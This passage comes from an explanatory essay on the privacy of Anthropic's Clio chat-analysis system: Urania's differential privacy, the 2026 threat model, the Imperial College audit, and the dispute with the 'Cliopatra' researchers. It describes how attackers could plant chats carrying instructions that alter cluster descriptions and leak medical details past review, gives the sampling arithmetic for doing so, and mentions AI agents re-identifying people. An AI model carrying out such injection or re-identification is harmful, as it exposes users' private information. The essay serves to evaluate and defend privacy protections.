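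Urania's guarantee applies to single chats, so it is much weaker for someone who discusses an illness in ten chats. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), by Google researchers, states that Urania's summaries "are not going to contain" sensitive data even if the keywords do. This claim goes further than the theorem, which doesn't rule out a sensitive word that appears in many chats. Researchers are still working to reduce the loss of detail. *SHIP* (2026), which calls Urania a differentially private version of Clio, compares five methods that guarantee differential privacy.

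### Anthropic's 2026 threat model

Clio's results became available to more people in August 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported that groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had each designed a study of about 250,000 chats. The researchers saw only the clusters and counts, which Anthropic then published. Anthropic also published the threat model that the 2024 paper had lacked.

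Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) lists four harms that an attacker might try to cause:

1. Linking an identifiable person to their use of Claude, for example by showing that a named person discussed their bankruptcy with it.
2. Learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, such as a serious illness.
3. Learning something sensitive about the members of a small, recognisable group, such as a local congregation.
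4. Linking an identifiable organisation to something it has not made public, such as a planned product.

An attack succeeds if it causes one of these harms, even if it doesn't single out one person. Narrowing a cluster to twenty people matters more if they want to end a relationship than if they like swimming. Anthropic doesn't specify a maximum group size, so the two sides could still disagree about a borderline result.

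The attacker is an outsider who works only from published data. Anthropic assumes that the attacker knows the whole method, can use anything the public can obtain, and has the most capable AI models. The last assumption is realistic, because *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, January 2026) reported using AI agents to re-identify scientists from interview transcripts in another Anthropic dataset. However, transcripts reveal far more than cluster descriptions do.

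Anthropic judged that an attacker could plant chats, but that the effort would be "far out of proportion to the reward". The attacker would have to plant them before the study, without knowing its dates or questions, because Anthropic publishes both afterwards. Enough of the planted chats would then have to be in the random sample, form a cluster above the minimum size, and pass automated and human review.

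Random sampling is the strongest of these obstacles. Suppose a study draws 250,000 chats from 100 million, or one in 400. An attacker who wants about 49 planted chats in the sample has to send nearly 20,000, and the number drawn will typically differ from 49 by about seven. The target's own chat has a one in 400 chance of being sampled. If the attack works on 2% of the targets whose chats are sampled, as it did among 100,000 chats, it succeeds for about one target in 20,000.

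The review is a weaker obstacle. Cliopatra's leaks got past the automated check every time, and Annamalai and colleagues expect one version of the attack to get past human reviewers too. They designed it to produce descriptions that look like an ordinary request and seldom mention the patient's age, gender or symptoms. In its reasoning, Anthropic also describes the attack as a way to "move a handful of abstracted cluster labels" and doesn't mention planted instructions that change what a description contains.

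### The two-week audit

Anthropic gave the threat model and the clusters it planned to publish to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, which mainly studies systems from an attacker's point of view. The lab had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more, to identify users or otherwise violate the threat model. According to Anthropic, the lab found no violations.

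The auditors linked one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence, because the description contained phrases specific to that software. Anthropic decided this was outside the threat model, since nobody could connect the project to a particular person, small group or organisation. That seems right for a tool that thousands of strangers use. Linking a cluster to a company's internal tool would be different, but Anthropic considered such a leak very unlikely, because the studies excluded business customers and a cluster has to include many unrelated users.

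Anthropic updated the threat model after giving it to the auditors, and the appendix contains only the new version. That version refers to the auditors' finding when it explains why identifying a tool is not in itself a privacy harm. Without the original, readers can't check how it treated such cases. Publishing both versions would have let them check whether Anthropic had narrowed the claim to fit the result.

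The audit is reasonable evidence about this release because the auditors were experts and had the same data as any outsider. It provides no evidence about planted chats, since the auditors received clusters from chats Anthropic had already sampled. Two weeks is also a short audit for data that will stay public indefinitely, and future attackers may have better AI models or more information about the users.

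Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially, which should also make planting harder. With a minimum of 500, an attacker would need to plant ten times as many chats. If the model that writes the description still reads only 50 chats, there is a one in ten chance that the target's chat is among them.

### Which attackers belong in the claim

The 2024 claim was hard to test because it didn't specify an attacker. A defender could have dismissed Cliopatra by saying that Clio was never meant to withstand planted chats. The 2026 claim is falsifiable. Someone would refute it by using the published clusters to show that a named person discussed an illness with Claude. Cliopatra doesn't refute it, because its attacker plants chats, which the threat model excludes.

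Annamalai and colleagues think a realistic threat model has to include attackers who plant chats. Anyone can open accounts and write chats, and Tamkin and colleagues found networks of automated accounts on Claude. They found these networks with Clio, so Anthropic might also notice a planting campaign. Annamalai and colleagues argue that privacy has to hold for every user, and that a few people may remain exposed even among millions of chats. They also believe similar systems at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google are vulnerable to planted chats, but they haven't attacked those systems.

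Anthropic argues that a threat model should focus on plausible attacks. Someone who already knows a target's age, gender and symptoms may have easier ways to learn the diagnosis than sending thousands of chats before a study whose dates are secret. Planted chats also can't expose data that Anthropic has already released unless they were sent in time to be included, whereas NeuraCrypt's X-rays could be attacked after publication.

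In *Research highlight* (2026), Damien Desfontaines, a privacy consultant whose earlier work on differential privacy is used in Urania, objected to how Anthropic had made its original claim. He wrote that cryptographers don't take a new protocol seriously if its designers provide no robust security analysis with well-defined attackers. He wanted the same standard for systems that their designers call privacy-preserving, and asked designers who reject provable methods to explain why they don't need them. Tamkin and colleagues had explained only why such methods were difficult to use.

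Desfontaines conceded that Clio might not need differential privacy in practice. He assumed that Anthropic wasn't sharing the data publicly, probably had reasonable internal security, and analysed only a sample of chats. But the 2024 paper didn't rely on these assumptions and presented the design as private in itself. Desfontaines wrote the post by March 2026, and his first assumption no longer held after the August release. An outsider who plants chats no longer needs help from an employee who can see the results, because anyone can now read them.

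The threat model meets much of Desfontaines's demand, since it describes the attacker and gives reasons for leaving out planted chats. Those reasons rest on estimates that Anthropic could test. For a future study, it could add chats from 1,000 invented users, including invented diagnoses, to the traffic. It could then pay an outside team that did not know the study's dates or questions to plant chats and try to recover the diagnoses. Anthropic's reviewers could not know about the test. If the team recovered even a few diagnoses at a modest cost, Anthropic would have to add planting to the threat model. Only Anthropic can authorise this experiment, because anyone else would be attacking a live service that contains real people's chats.
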